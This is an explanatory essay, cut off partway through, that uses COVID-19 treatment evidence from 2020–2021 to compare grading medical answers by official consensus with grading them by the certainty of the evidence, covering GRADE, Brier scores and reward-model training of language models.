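# COVID-19 treatment evidence in 2020–2021 as a test of two ways to score answers: by official consensus or by certainty of evidence

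## Two ways to mark a medical answer

At the end of May 2020, a doctor asks whether steroids would help a COVID-19 patient who is on a ventilator. The World Health Organization (WHO) has just advised against using them routinely, in interim guidance dated 27 May. WHO's *Living guidance for clinical management of COVID-19* now lists that guidance as outdated. Less than four weeks after the doctor's question, a large British trial reports that dexamethasone, a cheap, common steroid, saves lives among patients on ventilators.

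Suppose the doctor gets three replies. One colleague says steroids do not help. Another says they do and recommends starting them today. A third says nobody knows yet, because the studies so far are weak and mostly concern other infections, so it would be better to hold off unless the patient can join a trial.

An examiner marking these replies on the day, without knowing what would happen in June, could use either of two methods. Under *consensus-matched scoring*, an answer gets marks if its conclusion agrees with the official position, meaning the dated advice of a named public body such as the WHO or the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The flat "no" and "nobody knows, hold off" both get full marks because they reach the WHO's conclusion. Under *certainty-graded scoring*, an answer gets marks if its direction and stated confidence fit the evidence available that day. "Nobody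 knows" does best under this method, and the flat "no" loses marks for being more confident than the studies justified. Although "Start them today" turned out to be right, it was a guess in May and does badly under both methods.

The best evidence gathered after an answer is given can be used to judge the marking schemes, but not to mark the answer, because nobody has that evidence at the time. If one scheme repeatedly rewards answers that soon prove wrong, that is a reason to distrust it.

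### Why the choice matters for language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to answer medical questions partly from doctors' judgements of their answers. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people bring the chatbot health questions each week, and that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 sample responses for the company. Researchers also use doctors' ratings to compare products. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), 149 US physicians compared answers from four systems in pairs, without knowing which system had written each answer.

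If raters mark by current advice, the model learns that advice, including any part that a trial will overturn a month later. In May 2020, a conscientious rater following the WHO guidance would have marked down an answer in favour of steroids and had no particular reason to mark down a flat "no".

A model produces far too many answers in training for doctors to read them all. Developers therefore collect a limited set of human judgements, often choices between two answers to the same question, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a human would prefer. The reward model gives each answer a numerical score, and training adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. This process uses no patient outcomes or trial results, so the score measures whatever the raters liked, including confident agreement with a guideline.

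A scoring rubric is a checklist with points. In HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI uses to test models, each item has a criterion, a positive or negative point value and a mark for whether the answer met it, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the items. Another language model can check answers against the rubric, and the points can then serve as a reward in training as well as a test score. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes such a system for questions about the heart. A computer can easily check a sum or a piece of code, but *ConRub-Med* (2026) points out that many open-ended medical questions have no comparable check. Developers therefore use rubrics instead.

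A rubric can score by consensus, with a criterion such as "advises against routine steroids", or by certainty of evidence, with one such as "states that the evidence is indirect and weak". Current practice contains some of both. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, come close to pure consensus-matching. They score a model's plan by how well it adheres to BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, and use the newest edition as the answer key for 630 scenarios about recently revised topics. OpenAI's physicians, by contrast, also look for answers that sound too confident. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for having no formal link between its rubrics and the hierarchy of medical evidence. It derives its own rubrics from authoritative guidelines with the help of evidence grades, so official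 advice is still the starting point.

When the answer key comes from doctors' votes, "consensus" may also mean less agreement than the word suggests. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians choose between two model answers to each of 7,034 medical queries and took the majority vote as the clinician consensus. All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs. The team then used the votes to guide the drafting of rubrics for training.

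Models can keep giving old advice even after they see the new. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models an old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The strongest model recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but carried it fully into its own advice in only 77.9%. In the small model they studied most closely, many failures were lost qualifications rather than old advice, but superseded content survived in 5.9% of responses, and in 10.7% where the revision concerned the strength or certainty of a recommendation. A model rewarded in training for the old advice might well do worse, though Zeng and colleagues did not test that.

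### Trials, observational studies and their numbers

To mark an answer by the evidence, an examiner needs some idea of what different studies can show.

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should be alike in everything except the treatment, apart from differences due to luck, which matter less as the trial grows. In an observational study, researchers follow patients whose treatment somebody else has already chosen. These studies are prone to confounding, which means that the patients who got the drug may differ from the others in ways that themselves affect the result. If doctors keep steroids for the patients who look most likely to die, the patients on steroids will die more often even if the drug does nothing, and perhaps even if it helps a little. Researchers can adjust only for factors they measured, such as age and oxygen levels. *Core GRADE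 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the confounding that remains, called residual confounding, as possible in every observational study. A case series is weaker evidence still, because it describes only people who had the treatment and has no comparison group.

The British RECOVERY trial of June 2020 illustrates the arithmetic. WHO's *Corticosteroids for COVID-19* (2020), the guideline that reversed the May advice, reports that 482 of 2,104 patients in the dexamethasone group died within 28 days (22.9%), against 1,110 of 4,321 under usual care (25.7%). The relative risk, which is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group, is 0.89. After adjusting for age, the investigators estimated the ratio of death rates at 0.83, or about a sixth fewer deaths. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio above 1 means more deaths with the drug. A hazard ratio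 is read in much the same way, but it compares how fast deaths occur during follow-up, so it also takes account of when patients die.

The 95% confidence interval for the 0.83 estimate was 0.75 to 0.93. Loosely, this is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. More strictly, if researchers ran the same trial many times and only chance affected the results, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true effect. A confidence interval does not account for confounding or sloppy conduct, so a large, badly confounded study can produce a very narrow interval around a wrong number.

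The width of the confidence interval matters too. For patients with milder COVID-19, the WHO reported a relative risk of death with steroids of 1.22, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.61. That is 39 more deaths per 1,000 patients, with a range from 12 fewer to 107 more. An answer claims too much if it concludes from the 1.22 that steroids kill these patients, or from the interval including 1 that steroids are safe for them.

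A meta-analysis pools the results of several studies into one estimate, giving more weight to those that provide more information. The WHO panel had one covering seven steroid trials in critically ill patients, with 1,703 people in total, or fewer than 250 per trial on average. It gave a relative risk of 0.80, with an interval of 0.70 to 0.91. Pooling helps when trials are small, but it does not correct bad data, which go into the average with the rest.

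Many of these results first appeared as preprints, manuscripts that researchers make public before independent experts have reviewed them. RECOVERY's preliminary report of 22 June 2020 prompted the WHO to start work on its new guideline before the peer-reviewed paper appeared. *Brazilian Guidelines for the pharmacological treatment of patients hospitalized with COVID-19* (Falavigna, Stein and colleagues, 2022) used preprints and press releases to inform the panel's discussions, but not to change a certainty grade. What evidence existed on a given day therefore depends partly on how preprints are treated.

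### Grading the evidence

The most widely used system for rating the certainty of evidence is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation). More than 100 organisations have endorsed it, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*. Assessors rate the evidence for each outcome separately, such as death within 28 days, using four certainty grades. The same trials can therefore yield a high grade for deaths and a low one for side effects. In the table, the meanings of the grades follow BMJ Best Practice, and the expectations about further trials follow Falavigna and colleagues.

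| Certainty grade | The true effect | Further trials |
|---|---|---|
| High | Very likely close to the estimate | Unlikely to change confidence in it |
| Moderate | Probably close to the estimate | May change confidence, and the estimate too |
| Low | May differ markedly from the estimate | Likely to have an important effect on confidence |
| Very low | Probably differs markedly from the estimate | Any estimate is uncertain |

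Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty and evidence from observational studies at low. Assessors can then take off one or two levels for each of five reasons. Risk of bias means flaws in the design or conduct of the studies, such as letting the staff who judge a patient's recovery know who got the drug. Imprecision means that the confidence interval is so wide that a sensible decision would differ between its two ends, or that there were few patients or few deaths. Inconsistency means that the studies disagree by more than chance would explain. Indirectness means that the evidence is about the wrong patients, a different version of the treatment or a stand-in outcome; a study of steroids in influenza is indirect evidence about COVID-19. Reporting bias, which many authors call publication bias, means that studies with disappointing results often go unpublished, so assessors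 have to guess at what is missing. Assessors can also raise a grade, mainly for observational studies that find a very large effect or a clear relation between dose and response, but they rarely do.

Grading certainty takes judgement. BMJ Best Practice states that two people could reasonably grade the same evidence differently. In the WHO's steroid review, two teams independently arrived at "moderate" but gave different main reasons for it. This is a real weakness in certainty-graded scoring, because the answer key is a judgement rather than a fact that anyone can look up. Language models are no obvious help. When Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, prompted 22 freely downloadable models to state the evidence grade of clinical claims, the models did no better than chance. Another question is whether the grades predict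 anything. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, observe that people who rely on a high grade expect later studies to hardly change the estimate, and that nobody had previously tested whether this was true.

### Certainty and advice are different things

A guideline panel bases its recommendation only partly on how certain it is of the evidence. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) lists the other factors: the balance of benefits, harms and burdens, what patients value, and then costs, feasibility, acceptability and fairness. The panel recommends for or against a treatment and rates the strength of that recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. A strong recommendation implies that nearly all informed patients would make the same choice, and a conditional (or weak) one implies that many would not.

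The strength of a recommendation usually matches the certainty of the evidence. Guyatt reserves strong recommendations for high or moderate certainty in all but special circumstances. In September 2020, for example, the WHO strongly recommended steroids for severe and critical cases on moderate-certainty evidence, and conditionally recommended against them for milder cases on low-certainty evidence. But recommendations also depend on other factors. The Brazilian panel had moderate-certainty evidence on tocilizumab, an anti-inflammatory drug, and considered it clinically indicated for some patients. It still made no recommendation for them, for reasons that further trials would not have changed: the drug's label did not cover the use, and hospitals might not have been able to get enough of it.

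The same panel suggested against giving ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, to hospitalised patients, on evidence of very low certainty. Its position was roughly that it could not tell whether the drug worked, so it advised against using it. Someone who says that ivermectin does not work claims more than the panel did, but will get full marks under consensus-matched scoring because that scheme compares only conclusions and ignores how certain the evidence is.

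### Why these four questions

The two schemes can give different scores to answers on four questions from 2020 and 2021: whether corticosteroids (the family of steroids that includes dexamethasone), the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin help against COVID-19, and whether the general public should wear masks. Public bodies dated their advice and revised it often, and the studies are dated too, so readers can reconstruct what a well-informed person could have known on a particular day. For the three drugs, large randomised trials later gave answers firm enough to check the early ones against. Masks are a harder case because the advice changed while the evidence stayed weak, and the later findings are also uncertain.

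Anyone who picks these questions now does so in hindsight. They are famous largely because official advice on them changed or came under attack, which biases the test against scoring by consensus, although ivermectin, where official caution held up, favours it. Reversals also happen outside the pandemic. The claims that Tayebi Arasteh assembled include 395 practices that were standard until a randomised trial overturned them. But without the total number of standard practices, that count can't show how much standard advice survives, and neither can four questions selected in this way.

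## The scoring rules and the design of the test

"Do steroids help?" is too loose a question to score, because a drug can help some patients and harm others, or shorten an illness without saving a life. The test uses four claims instead, each about a particular group of people and a particular outcome:

- Steroids lower deaths among COVID-19 patients who need oxygen or a ventilator.
- Hydroxychloroquine lowers deaths among patients in hospital with COVID-19.
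- Ivermectin prevents hospitalisation or death among outpatients, people who are ill but not in hospital.
- Advising the public to wear masks lowers infections.

The mask claim is about the advice to wear masks, not the masks themselves. A mask that filters well in a laboratory will not lower infections if people ignore the advice or take their masks off for dinner with friends.

"Lowers" needs a threshold, since almost any treatment must shift the death rate slightly up or down. A claim counts as true here only if the reduction is large enough for patients to care about. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls the smallest such effect the minimal important difference. If the treatment reduces deaths by less than this, or increases them, the claim is false.

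The six dates are 31 March, 15 May, 15 July and 31 December 2020, and 15 February and 31 December 2021. With four claims, that makes 24 occasions for marking. On each occasion, five imaginary respondents give a probability, p, that the claim is true.

| Answer | Value of p |
|---|---|
| Official-position | 0.9 if the public body advises for, 0.1 if against, 0.5 if it takes no position |
| Evidence-graded | The probability that the evidence of that date supports |
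| Always-yes | 0.9 |
| Always-no | 0.1 |
| Always-unsure | 0.5 |

The last three respondents have read nothing. Someone who says no to every new treatment will be right whenever one fails, and a good scoring rule should not reward that as knowledge. The official-position answer is also a caricature. It turns a cautious recommendation into near-certainty, like a student who has memorised the guideline but not the reasons for it.

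The official position is taken from the WHO and from a US body, which is the NIH guideline panel, the FDA or the CDC depending on the question. Because the WHO and the US body sometimes disagreed, the official-position answer has two versions, one following each, and its score is the average of the two versions' scores.

### The two scores

Consensus-matched scoring first converts p to a stance, which is "yes" if p is above 0.6, "no" if it is below 0.4, and "unsure" otherwise. An answer scores 1 if its stance matches the official stance and 0 otherwise. Its final score is the average of its scores against the WHO and the US body, so it can be 0, 0.5 or 1.

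Certainty-graded scoring uses the distance between the answer and the evidence:

certainty-graded score = 1 − (p − q)²

Here q is the probability of the claim given the evidence published by that date. It comes from the certainty grade:

| Certainty grade | q if the evidence favours the claim | q if the evidence goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Moderate | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Low | 0.65 | 0.35 |
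| Very low | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Where the evidence favours neither side, q is 0.5. These numbers are assumptions, because GRADE defines its levels in words. Another person could reasonably choose other values.

Turning a grade into a probability is at least consistent with what the grade means. Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues write in *GRADE Certainty Ratings* that the GRADE working group defined certainty in 2017 as certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold, or within a particular range. For example, the claim that an effect is larger than the smallest one that matters can be true or false.

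But the choice of threshold can change the grade. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues give the example of steroids for pneumonia caught outside hospital, where a meta-analysis found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. If the claim is that steroids save some lives, the whole interval supports it. If the claim is that they save at least 10 lives per 1,000, the interval straddles the threshold and the grade drops a level. If the evidence has no other faults, the same trials would give a q of 0.95 for the first claim and 0.80 for the second. The test accepts whatever threshold the published grading used, so q can vary for reasons unrelated to the trials.

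Experts' expectations offer a rough comparison for the table. Gartlehner and colleagues drew on a survey of 208 producers and users of systematic reviews, who expected at least 86% of high-grade estimates to remain stable as new studies arrived, and at most 33% of those with the lowest grade. The 86% is not far from 0.95. The 33% is much lower than 0.55, but the two are not directly comparable, because the study counted an estimate as stable only if its statistical significance did not change and the size of the effect stayed similar. If a drug first seems to halve deaths and later turns out to cut them by a tenth, the estimate is unstable, but the claim that the drug lowers deaths may still be true. Using 0.33 as q would also be absurd, because weak evidence for a drug would then count as evidence against it.

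### The Brier score as judge

Each scheme has a respondent who cannot lose. The evidence-graded answer sets p equal to q, so it always gets 1 under certainty-graded scoring. Under consensus-matched scoring nobody can beat the official-position answer, which gets 1 when the two bodies agree and 0.5 when they do not. To find out which scheme deserves more trust, the test needs a standard that neither scheme supplies. It uses the later outcome, y, which is 1 if the claim turned out to be true and 0 if it turned out to be false:

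outcome score = 1 − (p − y)²

The squared part, (p − y)², is the Brier score. A forecaster who gives a claim a probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false. The name comes from a 1950 paper by Brier. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters cannot improve their expected score by stating a probability other than the one they believe. It is strictly proper if doing so always worsens their expected score.

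Without the square, the score would reward exaggeration. Suppose a doctor thinks a claim has a 70% chance of being true, and the score is 1 minus the plain distance between p and y. The doctor's expected score is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p, which rises until p reaches 1. The honest answer earns 0.58 on average, and claiming certainty earns 0.70. With the square, the honest answer earns 0.79 and claiming certainty earns 0.70. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) lists the plain distance as improper. It classes the zero-one score, which gives a point when p is on the right side of 0.5, as proper but not strictly so. Honest answers do not lower the expected zero-one score, but 0.7 and 0.99 earn the same score.

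Other strictly proper rules can rank imperfect answers differently. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compares forecasts of 0.79 and 0.60 for an event whose true chance is 0.7. The quadratic rule gives 0.79 the better expected score because it is closer, while the logarithmic rule favours 0.60 because it penalises confident mistakes more heavily. The quadratic rule is the only strictly proper one whose expected loss depends solely on the distance between the forecast and the true chance. That is convenient here, but anyone who thinks confident errors in medicine are especially bad has a reason to prefer the logarithmic rule.

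The outcome score can't be one of the competing schemes, because nobody can calculate it on the day an answer is given. The comparison would also be unfair, since a scheme that already contains the outcome is bound to agree with it.

### What follows if the grades are calibrated

Suppose that the chance of y = 1, given everything known on the day, really is q. An answer p then has a Brier score of (1 − p)² with probability q, and of p² with probability 1 − q. On average:

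E[(p − y)²] = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= q − 2pq + qp² + p² − qp²

= p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

In the final line, the term q(1 − q) is the uncertainty in the question itself, which no respondent can reduce. It is 0.25 when q is 0.5 and about 0.05 when q is 0.95. The term (p − q)² is the respondent's own error, and certainty-graded scoring subtracts exactly this amount. The expected outcome score therefore equals the certainty-graded score minus q(1 − q). Because q(1 − q) is the same for every respondent on a given occasion, the two scores rank the respondents in the same order. The same holds for totals, provided that all respondents answer on all 24 occasions. Waghmare and Ziegel give the general form of this split, whose parts they call divergence and entropy.

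Witkowski and colleagues had already studied the same formula for another purpose. They wanted to pay or rank forecasters before the outcomes were known, because a question such as whether people will have travelled to Mars by 2030 can take years to settle. They therefore scored each forecast against a stand-in for the outcome, using the rule 1 − (forecast − stand-in)². They proved that this rule is strictly proper if and only if the stand-in is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true chance on average, though it may be off on any single question.

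Certainty-graded scoring uses q as the stand-in. The guarantee therefore depends on calibration, which means that about 80% of the claims given 0.80 should turn out to be true. Gartlehner and colleagues found that the grades were poorly calibrated overall, so calibration can't be assumed.

The scheme can tolerate a fair amount of miscalibration. If the real chance is r, then of any two answers the one closer to r does better on average, while certainty-graded scoring ranks the one closer to q higher. These can differ only if the midpoint between the two answers lies between q and r. For always-no, always-unsure and always-yes, the midpoints are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Their order is therefore the same whether low certainty is set at 0.65 or 0.58. It changes if moderate certainty is set at 0.68 instead of 0.80, because always-yes beats always-unsure at 0.80 but loses to it at 0.68. The values for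 moderate certainty, in favour and against, are therefore the ones in the table most worth arguing about.

Luck is a bigger problem, because the derivation concerns averages and the test has only four claims. A claim with a q of 0.65 is still false about one time in three. Each claim is scored on six dates, which makes 24 occasions, but its outcome is the same on every date, and four outcomes are too few for luck to cancel out. Because the later findings on masks are uncertain, the test includes two outcome scores for that claim, one with y as 1 and one with y as 0.

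### Why agreement with officials carries no guarantee

The formula for consensus-matched scoring contains neither q nor r. If both bodies advise against a drug, answers of 0.01 and 0.39 each score 1 and an answer of 0.5 scores 0, whatever the chance that the drug works. If that chance is one half, the answer 0.5 has an expected outcome score of 0.75 and the answer 0.01 has 0.51. Consensus-matched scoring ranks these two answers in the wrong order, and adding more such questions would not correct this.

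One could defend the scheme by treating official advice as an imperfect measurement of the truth. The instruments used to check weather forecasts also have errors. But *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) warns that such errors can lead to the wrong choice of best forecast. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes one way to correct for this, surrogate scoring rules, which estimate how often a noisy stand-in for the truth errs in each direction and adjust the scores to match. Applying them here would require estimating how often the WHO opposes treatments that work and how often it supports ones that don't, and four questions are far too few for that.

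The deeper difficulty is that a panel's advice doesn't reliably show how certain the evidence is. Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE Handbook*, encourage panels to make recommendations even when confidence in the effect is low, because doctors and patients still have to act. Neumann and Schünemann go further and argue that panels must do so. The handbook also describes cases in which a strong recommendation can rest on weak evidence. One is head-to-toe scanning for cancer in healthy people, where low-quality evidence suggests a benefit from early detection and high-quality evidence suggests possible harm or high cost. A panel can sensibly recommend strongly against it. The evidence on benefit still leans towards yes, with a q of about 0.65, but the official-position answer to "does early detection help?" would be 0.1. The panel has made no mistake, but it addressed whether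 to scan people, so its advice is the wrong answer key for whether early detection helps.

Even so, consensus-matched scoring will often do well. It gives full marks to the best of the three fixed answers if officials advise for a treatment only when its chance of working is above the upper halfway point, 0.7, advise against it only when the chance is below the lower one, 0.3, and otherwise take no position. Plenty of settled medicine probably fits that description. Officials may also know things that a grade leaves out, such as a research group's reputation or results they have seen in confidence, and their stance could then be a better guide to r than q is.

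Collective opinion can be a reasonable marking key. Witkowski and colleagues used it to score 426 forecasters who answered 98 questions about world politics. For each question, they averaged the forecasts, pushed the average away from 0.5, so that 0.70 became about 0.84, and scored each person against the result. When the number of questions was small, this predicted people's later accuracy nearly as well as scoring against the real outcomes did. But their consensus was a probability that an event would happen, which a recommendation such as "Do not use outside a trial" does not provide.

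### Coding the advice and the evidence

The test requires coding official documents as "for", "against" or "no position". A recommendation to use a treatment, strong or conditional, counts as "for". So does an emergency authorisation, though it is strictly a permission. A recommendation not to use the treatment counts as "against". A body that says the evidence is insufficient to recommend either way, or says nothing, has "no position".

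Advice to use a treatment only in clinical trials counts as advice against it. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2021) coded such advice the same way in *Analysis of COVID-19 Guideline Quality and Change of Recommendations*, a review of 92 guidelines from 2020. They also counted "insufficient evidence for or against" as against, which is unsuitable for this test because it would erase the difference between "no" and "unsure".

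A good objection to coding "only in trials" as against is that a panel can advise against using a drug without claiming that the drug fails. Schünemann and colleagues set three conditions for research-only advice: the evidence so far is insufficient to support a decision for or against, more research could greatly reduce the uncertainty, and that research would be worth its cost. A panel that follows their handbook therefore gives such advice because it does not know whether the drug works, and a fair translation into a probability might be 0.5.

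Advice to use a treatment "only in trials" is coded as "no" because consensus-matched scoring compares only conclusions, and a doctor whose patient can't join a trial hears that advice as "no". The objection to this coding is really an objection to the scoring scheme. But the coding also puts the official-position answer at a disadvantage, so any total that depends on it needs to be calculated a second time with "only in trials" coded as "no position".

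The rule for q is to use a certainty grade published by the date in question. This protects against hindsight, because anyone grading the May 2020 evidence today knows what happened in June. Published grades were scarce, and Zhao and colleagues found that 67 of their 92 guidelines used no system for rating evidence and recommendations. A review that gives no grade may still use GRADE's standard wording. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* lists this wording: a treatment "reduces" the risk at high certainty, "probably reduces" it at moderate, "may reduce" it at low, and has "very uncertain" effects at very low.

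Where no grading existed, q follows GRADE's starting points for trials and observational studies, with deductions for faults a reader could have seen at the time. This is the least rigorous part of the procedure, because hindsight can influence the deductions. Preprints count from the day they became public.

Treatments that do nothing need their own rule because good trials of them produce estimates close to zero. In *Rating certainty when the target threshold is the null*, Zeng, Hultcrantz and colleagues discuss a meta-analysis of seven trials with 9,595 heart patients, which compared a lower blood pressure target with the usual one. It found no difference in deaths, with a confidence interval from 10 fewer to 10 more per 1,000. Calling this "low-certainty evidence of benefit" would be misleading, and it is better to rate the certainty that there is little or no effect. If a difference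 of 5 deaths per 1,000 matters, the interval is too wide for high certainty, so the grade is moderate or low. This test would count that grade against the claim of benefit, with a q of 0.20 or 0.35, instead of the 0.65 it would get if coded as weak support.

### An invented drug, scored

In a hypothetical case, the claim is that drug Z lowers deaths among hospital patients. A few small trials favour the drug, and a published review rates the evidence as low certainty, so q is 0.65. The WHO advises using Z only in trials, which counts as against the claim. The US panel finds the evidence insufficient to recommend either way, so it has no position.

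The always-yes answer, for example, gives a p of 0.9, which counts as a "yes". That matches neither body's position, so its consensus-matched score is 0. Its certainty-graded score is 1 − (0.9 − 0.65)², or about 0.94. Its outcome score is 1 − (0.9 − 1)² = 0.99 if Z works and 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 if Z fails. The final column of the table is the average of those two outcome scores, weighted by 0.65 and 0.35.

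| Answer | p | Consensus-matched | Certainty-graded | Outcome score if Z works | Outcome score if Z fails | Expected outcome score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official-position | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Evidence-graded | 0.65 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Always-yes | 0.9 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Always-no | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Always-unsure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

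The certainty-graded and expected scores differ by q(1 − q) = 0.23 in every row, so both put the answers in the same order. Consensus-matched scoring gives the evidence-graded answer 0, although that answer has the best expected score, and gives always-no and always-unsure the same score. Certainty-graded scores here run only from 0.70 to 1.00, so only the order of the answers can be compared directly across the two schemes, not averages such as 0.84 under one and 0.5 under the other.

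Always-yes scores highest if Z works, and always-no does if it fails. The evidence-graded answer scores highest only on average over many drugs like Z, and only if the grade is about right. If claims with this grade came true 40% of the time instead of 65%, always-unsure would lead with an expected score of 0.75, and the evidence-graded answer would drop to 0.70, just behind the official-position answer at 0.71.

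The coding of research-only advice matters about as much. If the WHO's advice on Z counts as "no position", both versions of the official-position answer become 0.5. The official-position answer's certainty-graded score then rises from 0.84 to 0.98, and it moves from fourth place to a tie for second.

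## Corticosteroids: advised against, then shown to save lives

Many COVID-19 patients on ventilators have acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), in which inflamed lungs fill with fluid and can't pass enough oxygen into the blood. Some of that inflammation comes from the patient's own immune response. Steroids suppress this response, so they might help. But the immune response also clears the virus, so a steroid might prolong the infection and make the patient more vulnerable to others. Understanding these mechanisms wasn't enough to predict whether the benefit would outweigh the harm. The balance might also depend on timing, since patients may still need the immune response in the first days of illness, even if it damages their lungs a week later.

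### What other infections suggested

When the WHO first gave advice, nobody had completed a controlled trial of steroids in COVID-19 patients, so panels had to rely on evidence from influenza and from SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases. Russell, Millar and Baillie gathered much of this evidence in *Clinical evidence does not support corticosteroid treatment for 2019-nCoV lung injury*, a comment published in *The Lancet* on 7 February 2020.

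For SARS, they found four studies with conclusive data, all pointing to harm. Only one was a randomised trial, with 16 patients, none critically ill. The nine who got hydrocortisone, another steroid, had more virus in their blood in the second and third weeks. The other three studies linked steroids to psychosis at high doses, to diabetes and to the death of bone tissue. None of these findings concerned mortality.

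In a study of 309 critically ill adults with MERS, about half received steroids. Their adjusted odds ratio for death was 0.8 (confidence interval 0.5 to 1.1), where a value below 1 means lower odds of death than in patients who didn't receive steroids. The patients on steroids took longer to clear the virus.

Steroids looked worse in influenza, where ten observational studies with 6,548 patients gave a relative risk of death of 1.75. Confounding would produce the same pattern, and WHO's *Clinical management of severe acute respiratory infection (SARI)*, the interim guidance of 13 March 2020, notes that reviewers had judged the influenza evidence to be of very low to low quality for this reason. It also cites a later influenza study that adjusted for changes in patients' condition over time and found no effect on deaths.

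According to the RECOVERY trial's summary of existing guidance, the WHO had already advised on 28 January against routine steroids for viral pneumonia or ARDS outside clinical trials. The March guidance repeated the advice for viral pneumonia but made exceptions for patients with another reason to take steroids, such as asthma or septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. The WHO's stated grounds were "lack of effectiveness and possible harm". The studies, mostly of other diseases, had failed to show a benefit, but they could not establish a lack of effectiveness, since the MERS interval was wide enough to include a halving of the odds of death.

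Russell and colleagues went a little further than the WHO and wrote that steroids might be more likely to harm patients with the new virus than to help them. Like the WHO, they made an exception for clinical trials. One of them, Kenneth Baillie, later joined the writing committee of the trial that found the benefit.

### Intensive care specialists read the evidence differently

Experts could reasonably read the evidence differently from the WHO. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's *SSC COVID19 Guidelines* (2020), which European and American intensive care societies issued in March, weakly suggested steroids for ventilated patients with ARDS and weakly suggested against routine use in ventilated patients without it. The panel labelled the evidence low quality in both cases, but described it as very low quality in a remark beside the ARDS suggestion. Some panel members would have preferred to wait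 for direct evidence before making any recommendation.

The panel gave weight to seven randomised trials in 851 patients who had ARDS from various causes. Steroids cut deaths in those trials, with a relative risk of 0.75 (interval 0.59 to 0.95), and patients spent about five fewer days on a ventilator. When the panel pooled observational studies of influenza, steroids were associated with more deaths, with an odds ratio of 2.76. For earlier coronaviruses the figure was 0.83, but the interval of 0.32 to 2.17 was too wide to show whether steroids helped or harmed.

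The disagreement was largely about whether the closer evidence for COVID-19 came from randomised trials in patients with ARDS, mostly from other causes, or from confounded studies of patients with similar infections. Russell and colleagues had considered the ARDS trials and thought them a poor guide, because most of the patients did not have viral lung injury. In hindsight, those trials were the better guide. *ARDS and corticosteroids*, a recent review, reports that two American societies now judge with moderate certainty that steroids reduce deaths from ARDS in general, although most of the newer evidence comes from COVID-19 trials.

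The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published the first version of its panel's *Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Treatment Guidelines* (2020) on 21 April. The panel found too little data to recommend for or against steroids in ventilated patients with ARDS, and advised against routine use in ventilated patients without it. The panel also advised against routine use in hospital patients who were not critically ill, as Wüstner, Hogger and colleagues (2022) note in *Clinical Evidence Informing Treatment Guidelines on Repurposed Drugs for Hospitalized Patients*.

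By then, Wu and colleagues had followed 201 people with COVID-19 pneumonia in Wuhan and reported a hazard ratio for death of 0.38 with methylprednisolone, another steroid. The confidence interval was 0.20 to 0.72, so even its upper end meant a death rate more than a quarter lower. But the figure comes from only the 84 patients who had ARDS, as Bhardwaj and Siuba (2020) point out, and Wu and colleagues had not adjusted it for differences between patients. The NIH panel and the Surviving Sepsis Campaign discounted it for that reason.

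Without an adjusted analysis, nobody could tell whether the biases, on balance, made steroids look better or worse than they were. Confounding usually makes steroids look worse, so the true benefit could have been even larger. But other biases favour the drug. For instance, a patient has to survive long enough to receive a steroid, so people who die within hours of getting worse tend to be counted as untreated.

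### The RECOVERY trial

RECOVERY is a platform trial, a randomised trial that tests several treatments at once against a shared comparison group. Investigators can add or drop treatments without starting a new trial. RECOVERY ran at 176 British hospitals (Horby, Lim and colleagues, 2021). A doctor entered the patient's details on a website, and a computer randomly assigned the patient to usual care or one of the available treatments. Patients were twice as likely to be assigned usual care as dexamethasone. The dexamethasone dose was 6 mg a day for up to ten days, by mouth or into a vein.

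The investigators required only one follow-up form per patient, and their main outcome was death from any cause within 28 days. Doctors and patients knew who was getting the drug, but it is hard to misjudge whether someone has died. Knowing the treatment would have been a serious flaw if the outcome had been how well patients felt.

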